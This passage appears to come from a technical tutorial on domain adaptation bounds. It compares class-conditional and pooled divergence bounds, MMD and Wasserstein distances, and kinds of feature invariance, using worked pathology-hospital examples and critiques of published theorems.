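All three features have a source risk of 0.159. The pooled divergence is 0 both for the feature that transfers perfectly and for the one whose meaning reverses, so a learner relying on pooled divergence would rank the other feature last. Ranking the features by Ψ gives the same order as ranking them by target risk.

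### Distances that stand in for the G-divergence

A supremum over all heads is hard to compute when the features come from a neural network, so in practice methods use other distances. Each can compare two domains within a single class.

The simplest measure is the *difference of means*. *Domain-shift adaptation via linear transformations* (2022) notes that CORAL, an alignment method, matches the first two moments. CORAL therefore compares variances and the covariances between features as well as means.

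The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) uses a kernel k(x, x′), a function that scores how similar two points are. It represents each distribution by its *mean embedding*, which gives every point its average similarity to draws from that distribution. The MMD is the distance between two such embeddings:

MMD²(P, Q) = E k(Z, Z′) + E k(V, V′) − 2 E k(Z, V),

where Z and Z′ are independent draws from P, and V and V′ are independent draws from Q. A kernel is *characteristic* if different distributions always have different embeddings. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic. A linear kernel is not, and with it the MMD is just the difference of means.

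The *Wasserstein distance* between P and Q is the smallest average distance that probability mass has to move to turn P into Q.

The table compares four pairs of distributions for one class. The MMD column uses the Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2).

| Source → target | G-divergence, thresholds | Means | Variances | MMD | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(1, 1) → N(0.5, 1) | 0.197 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.217 | 0.5 |
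| N(0, 1) → N(0, 4) | 0.161 | 0 | 3 | 0.307 | 0.798 |
| N(0, 1) → −1 or 1, equally often | 0.341 | 0 | 0 | 0.209 | 0.535 |
| Always 0 → always 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The difference of means does not detect the changes in the second and third rows. Comparing variances as well detects the change in the second row but not the third, where only the shape of the distribution changes. Means are enough when features are normal and the domain only shifts them, as in the first row, because the difference of means in units of the standard deviation then determines the total variation distance.

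The MMD with a Gaussian kernel and the Wasserstein distance are 0 only when the distributions are identical, but either can be tiny when the G-divergence is large. In the last row, a threshold between 0 and 0.001 separates the domains completely. Even in less extreme cases, the scale of the features can make the distance misleadingly small. Dividing every feature by 100 divides the Wasserstein distance by 100, although a head can undo the change by rescaling its threshold. The Wasserstein distance can also be large when the total variation distance is small. If 1% of a class's examples move 1,000 units away, the Wasserstein distance is 10 and the total variation distance is at most 0.01.

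The MMD also depends on the kernel's width. Making the kernel ten times as wide lowers the MMD in the second row from 0.307 to 0.024. A low MMD is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the kernel's width compares with the spread of the features.

A trained *domain discriminator*, the same kind of domain classifier that estimates the H-divergence but applied to one class at a time, comes closest to the definition. A perfectly trained threshold discriminator would reproduce the G-divergence column. A discriminator misses any difference that its family of functions cannot express or that training fails to find. In the second row, a threshold discriminator would give 0.161 even if the heads could use intervals, which would raise the divergence to 0.323. The discriminator should therefore be at least as flexible as the heads. Keeping the classes separate also requires more discriminators.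 *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a network with one discriminator for each class and another for all classes together, with each class weighted equally.

### Three kinds of invariance

Papers on domain generalisation use "invariant features" for at least three different properties. Shui, Wang and Gagné (2021), in *On the benefits of representation regularization in invariance based domain generalization*, set them side by side:

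- *Marginal invariance*: the distribution of φ(X) is the same in every domain.
- *Class-conditional invariance*: the distribution of φ(X) given Y is the same in every domain.
- *Label-conditional invariance*: the distribution of Y given φ(X) is the same in every domain. *Invariant risk minimisation*, a training method, aims for this by looking for features on which one head is optimal in every source.

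Features with the second property are *conditionally invariant* and have Ψ = 0 for any G. The toy hospital tables show how much the three can differ when the feature is the patch's colour and the heads can use it freely.

| Shift | Change in φ(X) | Change in φ(X) given Y (Ψ) | Largest change in P(tumour) at a given colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Label | 0.18 | 0 | 0.32 |
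| Class-conditional | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.19 |

Colour is perfectly invariant in the first row by the third definition and in the second row by the second definition. We can therefore infer little about Ψ from the claim that a method "learns invariant features" unless we know which kind of invariance it refers to.

Shui and colleagues prove a lemma giving conditions under which approximate class-conditional invariance implies the other two kinds of invariance, also approximately. If each class's feature distributions in any two sources are within κ of each other in total variation, and the L classes are equally frequent in every source, then the feature distributions pooled over classes differ by at most κ, and the probabilities of each class given the features differ by at most a constant times κ. Both differences are averaged over the feature values that the two sources share.

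The exact case, κ = 0, follows from two formulas:

P(φ(X)) = Σ_y P(Y = y) P(φ(X) | Y = y),

P(Y = y | φ(X)) = P(Y = y) P(φ(X) | Y = y) / P(φ(X)).

If two domains have the same class frequencies and class-conditional distributions, every other quantity in these formulas is also the same in both. The classes within a domain don't have to be equally frequent for this to hold. Shui and colleagues suggest resampling the sources to balance their classes. This makes class frequencies match across the sources, but resampling the target the same way would require its labels.

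In the label-shift table, colour is conditionally invariant, but tumour is rarer in the target. The share of dark patches therefore falls from 60% to 42%, which breaks marginal invariance. The probability that a dark patch contains tumour also falls, from 0.75 to 0.43, which breaks label-conditional invariance. Since 0.43 is below one half, the best head for the target labels every patch "normal", so no single head is optimal in both hospitals.

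Li and colleagues reply that the probability of a class given the features depends little on class frequencies when the features predict the class well. If 99% of tumour patches and 1% of normal ones were dark, the same change in frequencies would only lower the probability of tumour in a dark patch from 0.99 to 0.96. But the learner needs the importance weights more when the classes are harder to separate.

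### What Ψ leaves out and what can dominate it

A useless feature map can have a Ψ of 0, for example one that sends every input to the same point or one that outputs random noise. Ψ measures only how stable the features are across domains, so the source risk is needed to judge whether they are useful.

Gong and colleagues call a transformation trivial if the feature distributions of the classes are linearly dependent. With two classes, this means that both have the same distribution, so the features carry no information about the label. With three classes, features that separate classes 1 and 2 can still be trivial, for example if the distribution of class 3 is an equal mix of the other two. A target made up entirely of class 3 would then have the same feature distribution as a target split equally between classes 1 and 2.

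A single rare class can make Ψ large. Suppose a third class, folded tissue, makes up 1% of the target patches. The features of tumour patches are the same in every domain, as are those of normal patches, but some head recognises every fold in the source and none in the target. Ψ is then 1, whereas an average over classes, weighted by their target frequencies, would be 0.01. The learner may not know those frequencies, however, and the maximum covers all possible ones, including those of a target that consists mostly of folds. A rare class is also the hardest to compare reliably. Li and colleagues warn that matching class-conditional distributions can easily overfit when a class has few examples.

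Similarly, because Ψ takes the maximum over sources, adding another source hospital for a fixed φ can raise Ψ but never lower it. One hospital with an unusual scanner can determine Ψ, even if the others closely resemble the target.

### When conditionally invariant features are plausible

The usual argument for such features is causal. Gong and colleagues consider problems in which the label causes the input. Researchers call these problems *anticausal* because the classifier predicts a cause from its effects. P(Y) and P(X | Y) then describe separate processes, such as how common a disease is and what it does to tissue, and one can change without the other. The domain may alter the class frequencies and some effects of the label, but the effects it leaves unchanged are conditionally invariant. In the hospital case, the shape of cell nuclei might be one of these, while colour depends on the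 stain.

Wu and colleagues write the general anticausal model as

X = f_m(Y) + ε,

where f_m gives the typical input for each class in source m, and ε is random noise that is independent of Y and has the same distribution in every domain. The target has its own function f_T. Any coordinate on which all these functions agree is conditionally invariant. The three-feature example above is a case of this model, and only its first feature qualifies. The model allows a domain to shift each class by a different amount, but not to change the noise, so it excludes a scanner that makes the same feature more variable.

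Features that cause the label can be distributed differently within a class from one domain to another, even when the probability of the label given those features is fixed. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) studies problems with both causes and effects of the label, and assumes that a new domain directly changes only the distribution of the causes. The probability of the label given its causes then stays fixed, and so does the distribution of the effects given the label. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers have some disease in both of two cities, but that 40% of people smoke in the first city and 10% in the second. Smokers make up 87% of the patients in the first city and 53% in the second, so smoking contributes 0.34 to Ψ even though it predicts the disease equally well in both. For causes of the label, it is more natural to assume that the probability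 of the label given the features is the same in every domain.

Zhang and colleagues link each causal structure to an invariance. They divide the factors that generate an image into core factors, which are tied to the label, and non-core factors, such as style and background. If the core factors cause the label and have the same distribution in all domains, features that depend only on core factors have marginal invariance. If the label causes the core factors, these features have class-conditional invariance, even when class frequencies change. Zhang and colleagues suggest that, conversely, enforcing the invariance should help a network find core features, but they do not prove it, and the constant feature map shows that invariance alone isn't enough.

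Conditional invariance can fail when the label is too coarse, even if the stain and scanner stay the same. If "tumour" covers two subtypes, and one of them makes up 80% of tumours at one hospital and 40% at another, a feature that tells the subtypes apart differs by 0.40 between the hospitals within the tumour class. Conditional invariance therefore depends partly on who the patients are and how finely the pathologists labelled them.

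Gong and colleagues acknowledge that there may be too few conditionally invariant features to predict the label well. Their method therefore also allows features whose distribution within a class differs between domains by a shift and a change of scale, and it estimates and corrects that difference. For the class that moved from N(1, 1) to N(0.5, 1), subtracting 0.5 from the source feature would reduce the divergence from 0.197 to 0. The learner has to infer this correction from unlabelled target data, so the method relies on the same kind of untestable assumption as before.

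## The bound for known distributions: statement, proof and worked example

Now that Ψ is defined, we can state the class-by-class bound and prove it in four short steps. We assume for now that we know every distribution exactly, so there is no sampling error.

### The theorem

The *class error* e_m(y) = P_m(h(X) ≠ y | Y = y) is the share of class y that the classifier gets wrong in source m, and e_T(y) is the same share in the target. Let p_m(y) and p_T(y) be the frequencies of class y, so that the true importance weight is w_m(y) = p_T(y) / p_m(y). A learner who doesn't know the target frequencies has to use some other weights, ŵ_m(y). The weighted risk on source m is then

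R_m(h; ŵ) = Σ_y ŵ_m(y) p_m(y) e_m(y).

Theorem 6.A of Wu and colleagues is the inequality

R_T(h) ≤ (1/M) Σ_m R_m(h; ŵ) + (1/M) Σ_m max_y |w_m(y) − ŵ_m(y)| + Ψ.

The first term is the weighted source risk. The second is the largest error among each source's weights, averaged over the sources. If the weights are correct, this second term is 0 and only the weighted source risk and Ψ remain.

The theorem holds for every classifier g∘φ with g in G and for any weights. It doesn't assume label shift, covariate shift or any causal structure. It also holds for a classifier that the learner chose after looking at the data, because it concerns the distributions themselves and has no failure probability.

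### The proof

1. Split the target risk by class: R_T(h) = Σ_y p_T(y) e_T(y).
2. Replace each target class error by the source one. On examples of class y, the classifier is right exactly when the head predicts y. The probability of that prediction differs between the target and source m by at most Ψ, so e_T(y) ≤ e_m(y) + Ψ. The target frequencies add up to 1, which gives R_T(h) ≤ Σ_y p_T(y) e_m(y) + Ψ.
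3. Replace the true weights by the ones the learner uses. Since p_T(y) = w_m(y) p_m(y), the sum in step 2 is R_m(h; w). It exceeds R_m(h; ŵ) by Σ_y [w_m(y) − ŵ_m(y)] p_m(y) e_m(y). The products p_m(y) e_m(y) add up to the source risk, which is at most 1, so this excess is at most max_y |w_m(y) − ŵ_m(y)|.
4. Steps 1 to 3 give R_T(h) ≤ R_m(h; ŵ) + max_y |w_m(y) − ŵ_m(y)| + Ψ for each source separately. Averaging over the M sources gives the theorem.

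The argument in Step 2 also shows that e_T(y) is at least e_m(y) − Ψ. With the true weights, the target risk is therefore within Ψ of the weighted source risk. If Ψ is large, the target risk could be much higher or much lower than the weighted source risk.

Step 3 requires every class in the target to occur in every source, because otherwise a weight would be infinite. If a class occurs in the sources but not in the target, its weight is 0 and Ψ needs no comparison for it. *Partial Domain Adaptation via Importance Sampling-based Shift Correction* (2025) gives a similar bound for this case, with a class-conditional term that covers only the classes present in the target. *Locality-aware Private Class Identification for Domain Adaptation with Extreme Label Shift* (2026) also covers targets with new classes, and compares features only on the classes that both domains share. The new classes need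 a separate term, because a classifier that can only output source classes gets every example of a new class wrong. A new class that makes up 5% of the target therefore adds 0.05 to the target risk.

### A worked example with two sources

Suppose two source hospitals each supply equal numbers of tumour and normal patches. The target is a cancer centre where 80% of patches contain tumour.

| | Tumour | Normal |
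|---|---|---|
| Error in source A | 5% | 10% |
| Error in source B | 10% | 10% |
| Error in the target | 20% | 12% |
| Frequency in each source | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Frequency in the target | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Importance weight | 1.6 | 0.4 |

The true target risk is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.184. The weighted source risks are

- source A: 1.6 × 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.06,
- source B: 1.6 × 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10,

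and their average is 0.08.

Let G contain only the head in use. With two classes, the G-divergence for a class is then the change in its error. For tumour patches, the error differs from the target's by 0.15 in source A and 0.10 in source B. For normal patches, it differs by 0.02 in both. Ψ is the largest of these, 0.15, so with the true weights the bound is 0.08 + 0 + 0.15 = 0.23.

The bound exceeds the true risk of 0.184 by 0.046. Always answering "tumour" at the cancer centre has a risk of 0.20, so the classifier beats this constant answer, but the bound is too loose to show this.

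A larger G could raise Ψ, and therefore the bound, even if the classifier and its target risk stayed the same. But a Ψ that covers all of G is a property of the feature map, so the bound applies to any head the learner might later train on the same features.

Calculating Ψ in this example required target labels, which would also give the target risk directly. The theorem is useful when Ψ can be bounded without those labels. If a pathologist had good reason to believe that the error on each class would change by at most 0.05 between hospitals, the bound would be 0.13, and calculating it would require no target label information except the class frequencies. In this example, however, the error on at least one class changes by more than 0.05, and the target risk exceeds 0.13.

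### Where the excess comes from

The proof becomes an exact calculation if it keeps each class's own gap, e_T(y) − e_m(y), instead of replacing it by Ψ:

R_T(h) = (1/M) Σ_m R_m(h; w) + (1/M) Σ_m Σ_y p_T(y) [e_T(y) − e_m(y)].

The proof by Wu and colleagues first uses an average of this kind, with each class's divergence weighted by its target frequency, and then replaces it with the maximum. In the example, the average gap is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.124 for source A and 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.084 for source B. Their mean is 0.104, and adding 0.08 gives the true risk of 0.184, so the bound exceeds the true risk only because it uses the maximum.

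| Term added to the weighted source risk of 0.08 | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap over all sources and classes, Ψ | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Largest gap within each source, averaged over sources | 0.125 | 0.205 |
| Average gap over classes and sources | 0.104 | 0.184 |

The middle row is also a valid bound, because steps 1 to 3 apply to each source separately and require only that source's divergence. Source B alone gives 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20, which is lower than the bound from both sources. So adding a source doesn't necessarily tighten the bound.

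The average, unlike Ψ, depends on the target class frequencies, which the learner may not know.

Three other causes of slack do not appear in this example. The first is cancellation between classes. In the earlier example with normally distributed features, the second feature moves up by 1 in both classes. With a threshold at 0, the error on the lower class rises from 0.159 to 0.5 and the error on the upper class falls from 0.159 to 0.023, so the target risk is 0.261. The theorem treats the larger change as an increase in error for both classes, which alone raises the bound to 0.5.

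For the same feature, some of the bound's slack comes from the choice of head. Predictions with the threshold at 0 change by at most 0.341, but Ψ is 0.383 because it covers every threshold. The full bound is therefore 0.542, which is more than twice the true risk and higher than the 0.5 risk of guessing between two balanced classes.

With more than two classes, Ψ also counts changes in which wrong class the head predicts, but step 2 never uses these changes. A version of Ψ restricted to the correct class would be no larger than Ψ, and the same proof would work.

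### What happens with the wrong weights

A learner with no information about the target might set all the weights to 1, which gives the ordinary source risk. In the example, the source risks are then 0.075 and 0.10, with an average of 0.0875. The true weights are 1.6 and 0.4, so the largest error in the weights is 0.6 in both sources, and the bound is 0.0875 + 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.8375.

This is a very poor bound, and nearly all of the increase comes from step 3. The exact effect of changing the weights is Σ_y [w_m(y) − ŵ_m(y)] p_m(y) e_m(y), which is −0.015 for source A and 0 for source B. Setting the weights to 1 therefore overstates the weighted source risk by 0.0075 on average, so no correction is needed. The theorem adds 0.6 because it allows for a classifier that is wrong on every source example.

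Keeping the source risk in step 3, instead of replacing it by 1, gives a much smaller correction:

Σ_y [w_m(y) − ŵ_m(y)] p_m(y) e_m(y) ≤ R_m(h) max_y |w_m(y) − ŵ_m(y)|.

It comes to 0.6 × 0.075 = 0.045 for source A and 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06 for source B. Their average is 0.0525, and the bound falls to 0.29. However, the cruder correction depends only on the weights, so an analyst can study how well a method estimates them without considering the classifier.

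*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* has an earlier class-conditional bound, for one source and unweighted source risk, that avoids the problem in a similar way:

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + max_y e_S(y) × Σ_y |p_S(y) − p_T(y)| + 2(L − 1) Δ.

Here Δ is the largest change between domains in the probability that the classifier confuses one particular class with another. The class frequencies in the example differ by 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, and the largest class error in either source is 0.10, so the change in frequencies adds only 0.06. But with two classes the bound counts Δ twice, so the bound is 0.435 for source A and 0.36 for source B, about 0.40 on average. With ten classes it would count Δ eighteen times. This bound is better than Theorem 6.A at handling unknown class frequencies, but worse at handling changes within a class.

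A learner who knows nothing about the target frequencies can do better still by skipping the weights. After step 2, the target risk is at most Σ_y p_T(y) e_m(y) + Ψ. The sum is an average of the class errors, so it can't exceed the largest one:

R_T(h) ≤ max_y e_m(y) + Ψ.

In both sources the largest class error is 0.10, so this bound is 0.25. The bound holds for every mix of tumour and normal patches and is only 0.02 above the bound with perfect weights. The gap is larger when a rare class has a high error. If the classifier misses 60% of folded tissue in the sources, the bound is at least 0.60 even for a target with hardly any folds.

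### When the bound is exact

With the true weights, the theorem holds with equality when each class's error is exactly Ψ higher in the target than in every source. The simplest case is label shift with conditionally invariant features, where every gap and Ψ are 0. The opposite extreme is the example by Zhao and colleagues in which alignment flips the labels, so a head that is perfect on the source gets every target example wrong. Both class errors rise from 0 to 1, so Ψ is 1 and the bound is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, which equals the true target risk.

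The bound also equals the target risk in the less extreme case where the two normal distributions swap places, because both class errors rise by exactly Ψ. These examples rule out a general bound equal to the weighted source risk plus half of Ψ, or plus any other fraction of it. A tighter theorem has to use more information than Ψ alone, such as the separate gaps for each class.

### What became of the joint error

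Theorem 6.A omits the pooled bound's third term, the joint error λ, which is the smallest total risk that one classifier can achieve on source and target. The bounds differ in this way because different things can be inferred from a feature distribution in each proof.

The pooled distribution of φ(X) determines how often a head predicts each class, but not how often the head is right. In their proof, Ben-David and colleagues therefore substitute the best joint classifier for the labels and consider how often h disagrees with it. The joint error measures how good the substitute is. They explain that their bounds have to be relative to a benchmark classifier because they make no strong assumptions about how the data arise. Theorem 6.A compares feature distributions within each class y, where the correct answer is fixed. An error then means that the head does not predict y, which depends only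 on the features, so the proof needs no benchmark.

But the distribution of target features within a class depends on the target labels, so the learner can't observe it either. In the label-flipping example, the pooled bound is 0 + 0 + 1, where the 1 is λ. The class-by-class bound has the same three numbers, but the 1 comes from Ψ.

The impossibility theorems of Ben-David and colleagues rest on pairs of targets with the same inputs and opposite labels, and such a pair shows that something like this has to happen. If the two classes are equally frequent, both targets have the same class frequencies, true weights and weighted source risk R̄, and any classifier's risks on them add up to 1. If Ψ and Ψ′ are the divergences for the two targets, adding the two bounds gives

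1 ≤ 2R̄ + Ψ + Ψ′.

For a classifier with a source risk of 0.159, Ψ and Ψ′ must add up to at least 0.683. The swapped normal distributions meet this limit exactly, because Ψ is 0 for the target that keeps the source labels and 0.683 for the one that exchanges them. A learner cannot determine which of the two values applies from source data and unlabelled target data. Theorem 6.A needs the assumption that Ψ is small, just as the pooled bound needs the assumption that the joint error is small.

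A small Ψ also limits the joint error. With one source, any head g in G gives

λ(φ) ≤ R_S(h) + R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + R_S(h; w) + Ψ.

So if Ψ and the class errors on the source are all small, λ(φ) is small too. The swapped distributions again give equality, since their joint error is 1 and 0.159 + 0.159 + 0.683 is also 1 after rounding.

The converse needs more conditions. Suppose that reweighting the source classes makes the pooled source features match the pooled target features exactly. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* proves that, for any classifier h built on those features, the total variation distance between source and target features is then, in every class, at most

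[R_S(h) × largest weight + R_T(h)] / (smallest target class frequency).

Since Ψ can't exceed the largest of these distances, a single classifier with low risk on both domains guarantees a small Ψ. If both risks are 0, Ψ is 0. Otherwise, the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of classes grows. With a risk of 0.05 on each domain and equal class frequencies in both, the limit on Ψ is 0.20 for two classes and 1 for ten, which doesn't restrict Ψ at all.

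The two assumptions are therefore closely related, but the resulting bounds can differ widely. The table compares them on the earlier examples. In the row for folded tissue, folds make up 1% of patches in both domains. In the source, the features distinguish all three kinds of patch perfectly, but in the target, folds have the same features as normal tissue.

| Example | Weighted source risk | Ψ | Class-by-class bound | Pooled bound | True target risk |
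|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy hospitals, covariate shift | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Toy hospitals, label shift | 0.26 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| Toy hospitals, class-conditional shift | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Swapped normal distributions | 0.159 | 0.683 | 0.841 | 1.159 | 0.841 |
| Labels flipped by alignment | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Folded tissue | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

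The class-by-class bound is at least as tight as the pooled bound in the first five rows, and under label shift it is exact while the pooled bound is useless. In the last row the pooled bound is tighter. Only 1% of the features move, so the pooled divergence and the joint error are 0.01 each, while Ψ is computed as if the change in folds could affect every patch. In the first row, the classifier does better on the target than on the source, yet neither bound can guarantee an error as low as the 0.25 that comes from always answering "normal".

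*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* says its bound has an advantage over the pooled bounds because it contains no unknown labelling functions. The advantage is limited because the bound's class-conditional term requires target labels, as the paper acknowledges when it turns to training methods.

An assumption about Ψ may still be preferable for a practical reason. Ben-David and colleagues argue that a domain expert should be able to judge whether an assumption holds for the task at hand. A pathologist can judge whether tumour nuclei look alike in slides from two laboratories more easily than whether some unspecified head would do well on both. But this advantage exists only when the features have a recognisable meaning. If the features are a thousand numbers from the last hidden layer of a neural network, the pathologist has little basis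 for judging either quantity.

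## Other forms of the bound

Theorem 6.A measures distance with the G-divergence, takes the largest value over sources and classes, and handles class frequencies with importance weights. Other theorems differ on each of these points. Some are much tighter than Theorem 6.A on certain targets and vacuous on others.

The bounds differ largely because their proofs factorise the joint distribution of features and labels differently. Theorem 6.A uses P(Y) P(φ(X) | Y), so it compares class frequencies and the features within each class. Several other bounds use P(φ(X)) P(Y | φ(X)), so they compare the pooled features and the labels given those features.

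### Pooled features, then labels given features

Take one source S, and let e_S(z) and e_T(z) be the classifier's error rates on source and target examples with feature value z. Then

R_T(h) = R_S(h) + Σ_z [P_T(z) − P_S(z)] e_S(z) + Σ_z P_T(z) [e_T(z) − e_S(z)].

The middle sum is the effect of changing the features while keeping the source's labelling, and the last sum is the effect of then changing the labels. In the toy hospitals with class-conditional shift, the two sums are 0.025 and 0.175, and together they raise the risk from 0.20 to 0.40. *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2020) proves an equality of this kind for cross-entropy loss when the head outputs the source's class probabilities.

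The equality requires target labels. To get a bound, one replaces each sum with a distance that doesn't depend on the classifier. Phung, Le and colleagues (2021), in *On Learning Domain-Invariant Representations for Transfer Learning with Multiple Sources*, do this for any loss between 0 and a constant B. Their Theorem 1 is

R_T(h) ≤ Σ_m π_m R_m(h) + B max_m E_m‖P_T(Y | X) − P_m(Y | X)‖₁ + B√2 d_½(P_T(φ(X)), Σ_m π_m P_m(φ(X))).

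Here R is the average loss, the weights π_m add up to 1, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences over classes. The last term uses a form of the *Hellinger distance*,

d_½(P, Q) = [2 ∫ (√p − √q)²]^½,

where p and q are the densities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that don't overlap.

The middle term, which Phung and colleagues call "label shift", compares the labels of the same input in two domains, like the labelling gap in the older pooled bounds. It does not measure a change in class frequencies, and the toy hospitals show how much the two quantities can differ. Both columns sum absolute differences over the two classes.

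| Shift | Change in class frequencies | Middle term of Theorem 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate | 0.50 | 0 |
| Label | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Class-conditional | 0 | 0.33 |

Theorem 1 is false as printed if φ merges inputs that have different labels. Johansson and colleagues' square is a counterexample. If φ keeps only the horizontal coordinate, the middle term and the Hellinger distance are both 0, so the theorem would imply that the rule "left means 1" has a target risk of 0, but its actual risk is 1.

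The error is in the step from features back to inputs. Phung and colleagues prove this step for two labelling rules averaged over the same input distribution, but apply it to a source and a target with different input distributions. The theorem becomes correct if the middle term compares P(Y | φ(X)) instead of P(Y | X). In the square, the corrected term is 2 and the bound holds. But the corrected term depends on φ, so it is not a fixed property of the domains, as Phung and colleagues describe it, and training can increase it.

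The constants are also larger than necessary. The loss lies between 0 and B, so its average can change by at most B times the total variation distance, which is half the integral of |p − q|. The proof uses the whole integral, and does the same for the labels, so both terms can be halved.

Theorem 3 of Phung and colleagues replaces the distance between the target and the source mixture with distances from the target to each source and between pairs of sources. It follows from Theorem 1 by the triangle inequality, so it is never tighter than Theorem 1. With M equally weighted sources, its coefficients grow like √M, so nine identical sources give three times the distance term that one would. An earlier line of the proof bounds the squared distance to the mixture by the average squared distance to the sources, and stopping there would avoid this growth. Phung and colleagues also prove a trade-off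 between alignment and target loss when class frequencies differ.

### A label term that is always zero

*Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* aims to give input distributions and labels given inputs a term each. For one source, its bound has the form

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + D_inputs + D_labels + λ,

where λ is the joint error. With several sources it compares the target to the nearest mixture, and adds the largest differences between pairs of sources.

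The paper writes the labels as −1 and 1 and replaces each classifier h by the function m(x, y) = y·h(x), which is 1 when h is right and −1 when it is wrong. The paper's divergences measure how often two such functions, m and m′, differ. But y·h(x) and y·h′(x) differ exactly when h(x) and h′(x) do, whatever y is. D_labels is therefore always 0, and D_inputs is the ordinary HΔH-divergence. Changes in the labels affect the bound only through λ, as in the older pooled bounds.

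In the paper's example, the two classes have normal features with means −1 and 1 and variance 1 in both domains, but the second class makes up 90% of the source and 10% of the target. Halfway between the means, the probability of the second class falls from 0.9 in the source to 0.1 in the target, yet D_labels is still 0. The joint error is 0.317, compared with 0.140 if the target had the same class frequencies as the source.

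The full bound also has a margin term, which is the maximum loss times the share of source examples that the classifier gets wrong or only narrowly right. The proof introduces this term by counting the loss on those examples a second time. The bound is still valid with the term, but would be tighter without it. Large margins may still help in practice, though this theorem gives no reason to expect that they will.

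### An average of Wasserstein distances within classes

Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, return to comparing domains one class at a time. They pool the sources into a single mixture S. Let r_S(y) and r_T(y) be the average losses on class y, and let W₁(y) be the Wasserstein distance between source and target features of that class. Their main bound is

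R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + Σ_y |p_T(y) − p_S(y)| r_S(y) + Λ Σ_y p_T(y) W₁(y).

The constant Λ comes from a *Lipschitz condition* on the loss ℓ:

|ℓ(g(z), y) − ℓ(g(z′), y)| ≤ Λ d(z, z′) for all features z, z′ and every class y,

where d is the distance between features. In words, moving a feature by one unit changes the loss by at most Λ. The proof has three steps:

1. Split the change in risk: R_T(h) − R_S(h) = Σ_y [p_T(y) − p_S(y)] r_S(y) + Σ_y p_T(y) [r_T(y) − r_S(y)].
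2. Bound the first sum by taking absolute values.
3. Bound each difference in the second sum with *Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality*, which states that W₁(P, Q) is the largest value of E_P[u] − E_Q[u] over all functions u with Lipschitz constant 1. The loss divided by Λ is one such function, so r_T(y) − r_S(y) ≤ Λ W₁(y).

Step 3 needs only the easier half of the duality. W₁(y) is the smallest average distance by which the source features of class y can be moved onto the target features. Moving an example's features by a distance d changes its loss by at most Λd, so the average loss changes by at most ΛW₁(y).

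The 0–1 loss is not Lipschitz under ordinary distances because it jumps at the decision boundary. A *ramp loss* avoids the jump by staying at 1 on the wrong side of the boundary and falling linearly to 0 over some distance on the correct side. Since it is never below the 0–1 loss, an upper bound on the average ramp loss also bounds the risk.

Suppose every tumour patch has feature value 2 in the source and 1.9 in the target, and every normal patch moves from −2 to −2.1. A threshold at 1.95 separates the two domains' tumour patches perfectly, so Ψ is 1 for threshold heads and Theorem 6.A gives a vacuous bound. With the classifier's threshold at 0, a ramp loss that reaches 0 at distance 2 from the threshold has Λ = 0.5, and the source loss is 0. Both classes move by 0.1, so the new bound is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, while the true risk is 0.

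The Wasserstein form is loose when the shift is large compared with the margin. In the earlier example where both normal distributions move up by 1, the best ramp width gives a bound of about 0.98, while Theorem 6.A gives 0.542 and the true risk is 0.261. Rescaling the features and the head together changes the Wasserstein distance but not the bound, because Λ changes by the inverse factor.

Pooling the sources can reduce their divergence from the target. If 20% of tumour patches are dark in one hospital and 80% in another, and each supplies half the tumour patches, the mixture matches a target where 50% are dark. Theorem 6.A compares the target with each hospital separately, so Ψ is at least 0.30 if the heads can use colour.

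Anyone who knows the target frequencies can get a tighter bound by using the exact sum instead of the frequency term. In the cancer-centre example, the frequency term adds 0.0525, although the exact effect from step 1 is −0.0075. The absolute values help only if one knows roughly how much the frequencies change but not in which direction. Shui and colleagues avoid target frequencies by bounding an error that gives every class equal weight.

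Yeom and colleagues next try to replace the Wasserstein distances with a training loss that pulls features towards the centres of the same class in other domains. Their inequality is

Σ_y p_T(y) W₁(y) ≤ alignment loss + scatter within the sources + R,

where R is the diameter of the feature space. No feature can move further than R, so R alone already bounds the left-hand side. The inequality would therefore hold whatever the alignment loss was, and it gives no evidence that reducing this loss reduces the Wasserstein distances.

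An intermediate step in the proof gives a stronger version, which subtracts log N from the right-hand side, where N is the number of class centres in the loss. Suppose there are three sources and seven classes, all features have length 1, the domains match perfectly and the classes are as far apart as possible. The printed bound on the Wasserstein term is 3.93, although R is only 2. The stronger version gives 0.89, which is informative but still far from the true value of 0.

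They also state a bound for arbitrary targets that adds Λ times the Wasserstein distance between the target and a mixture of sources. This distance has to be between joint distributions of features and labels, because the distance between pooled feature distributions would be 0 for the swapped normal distributions, despite their high target risk. The Lipschitz condition above covers only movement within a class, so this bound also needs a condition on how much the loss can change when the label changes.

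### Domains drawn at random

The bounds so far treat the target domain as fixed. Dong, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*, instead assume that the source and target domains are drawn from a distribution over possible domains, with the target drawn independently of the sources. They compare both the average source risk and the target risk with R̄(h), the average risk over all possible domains.

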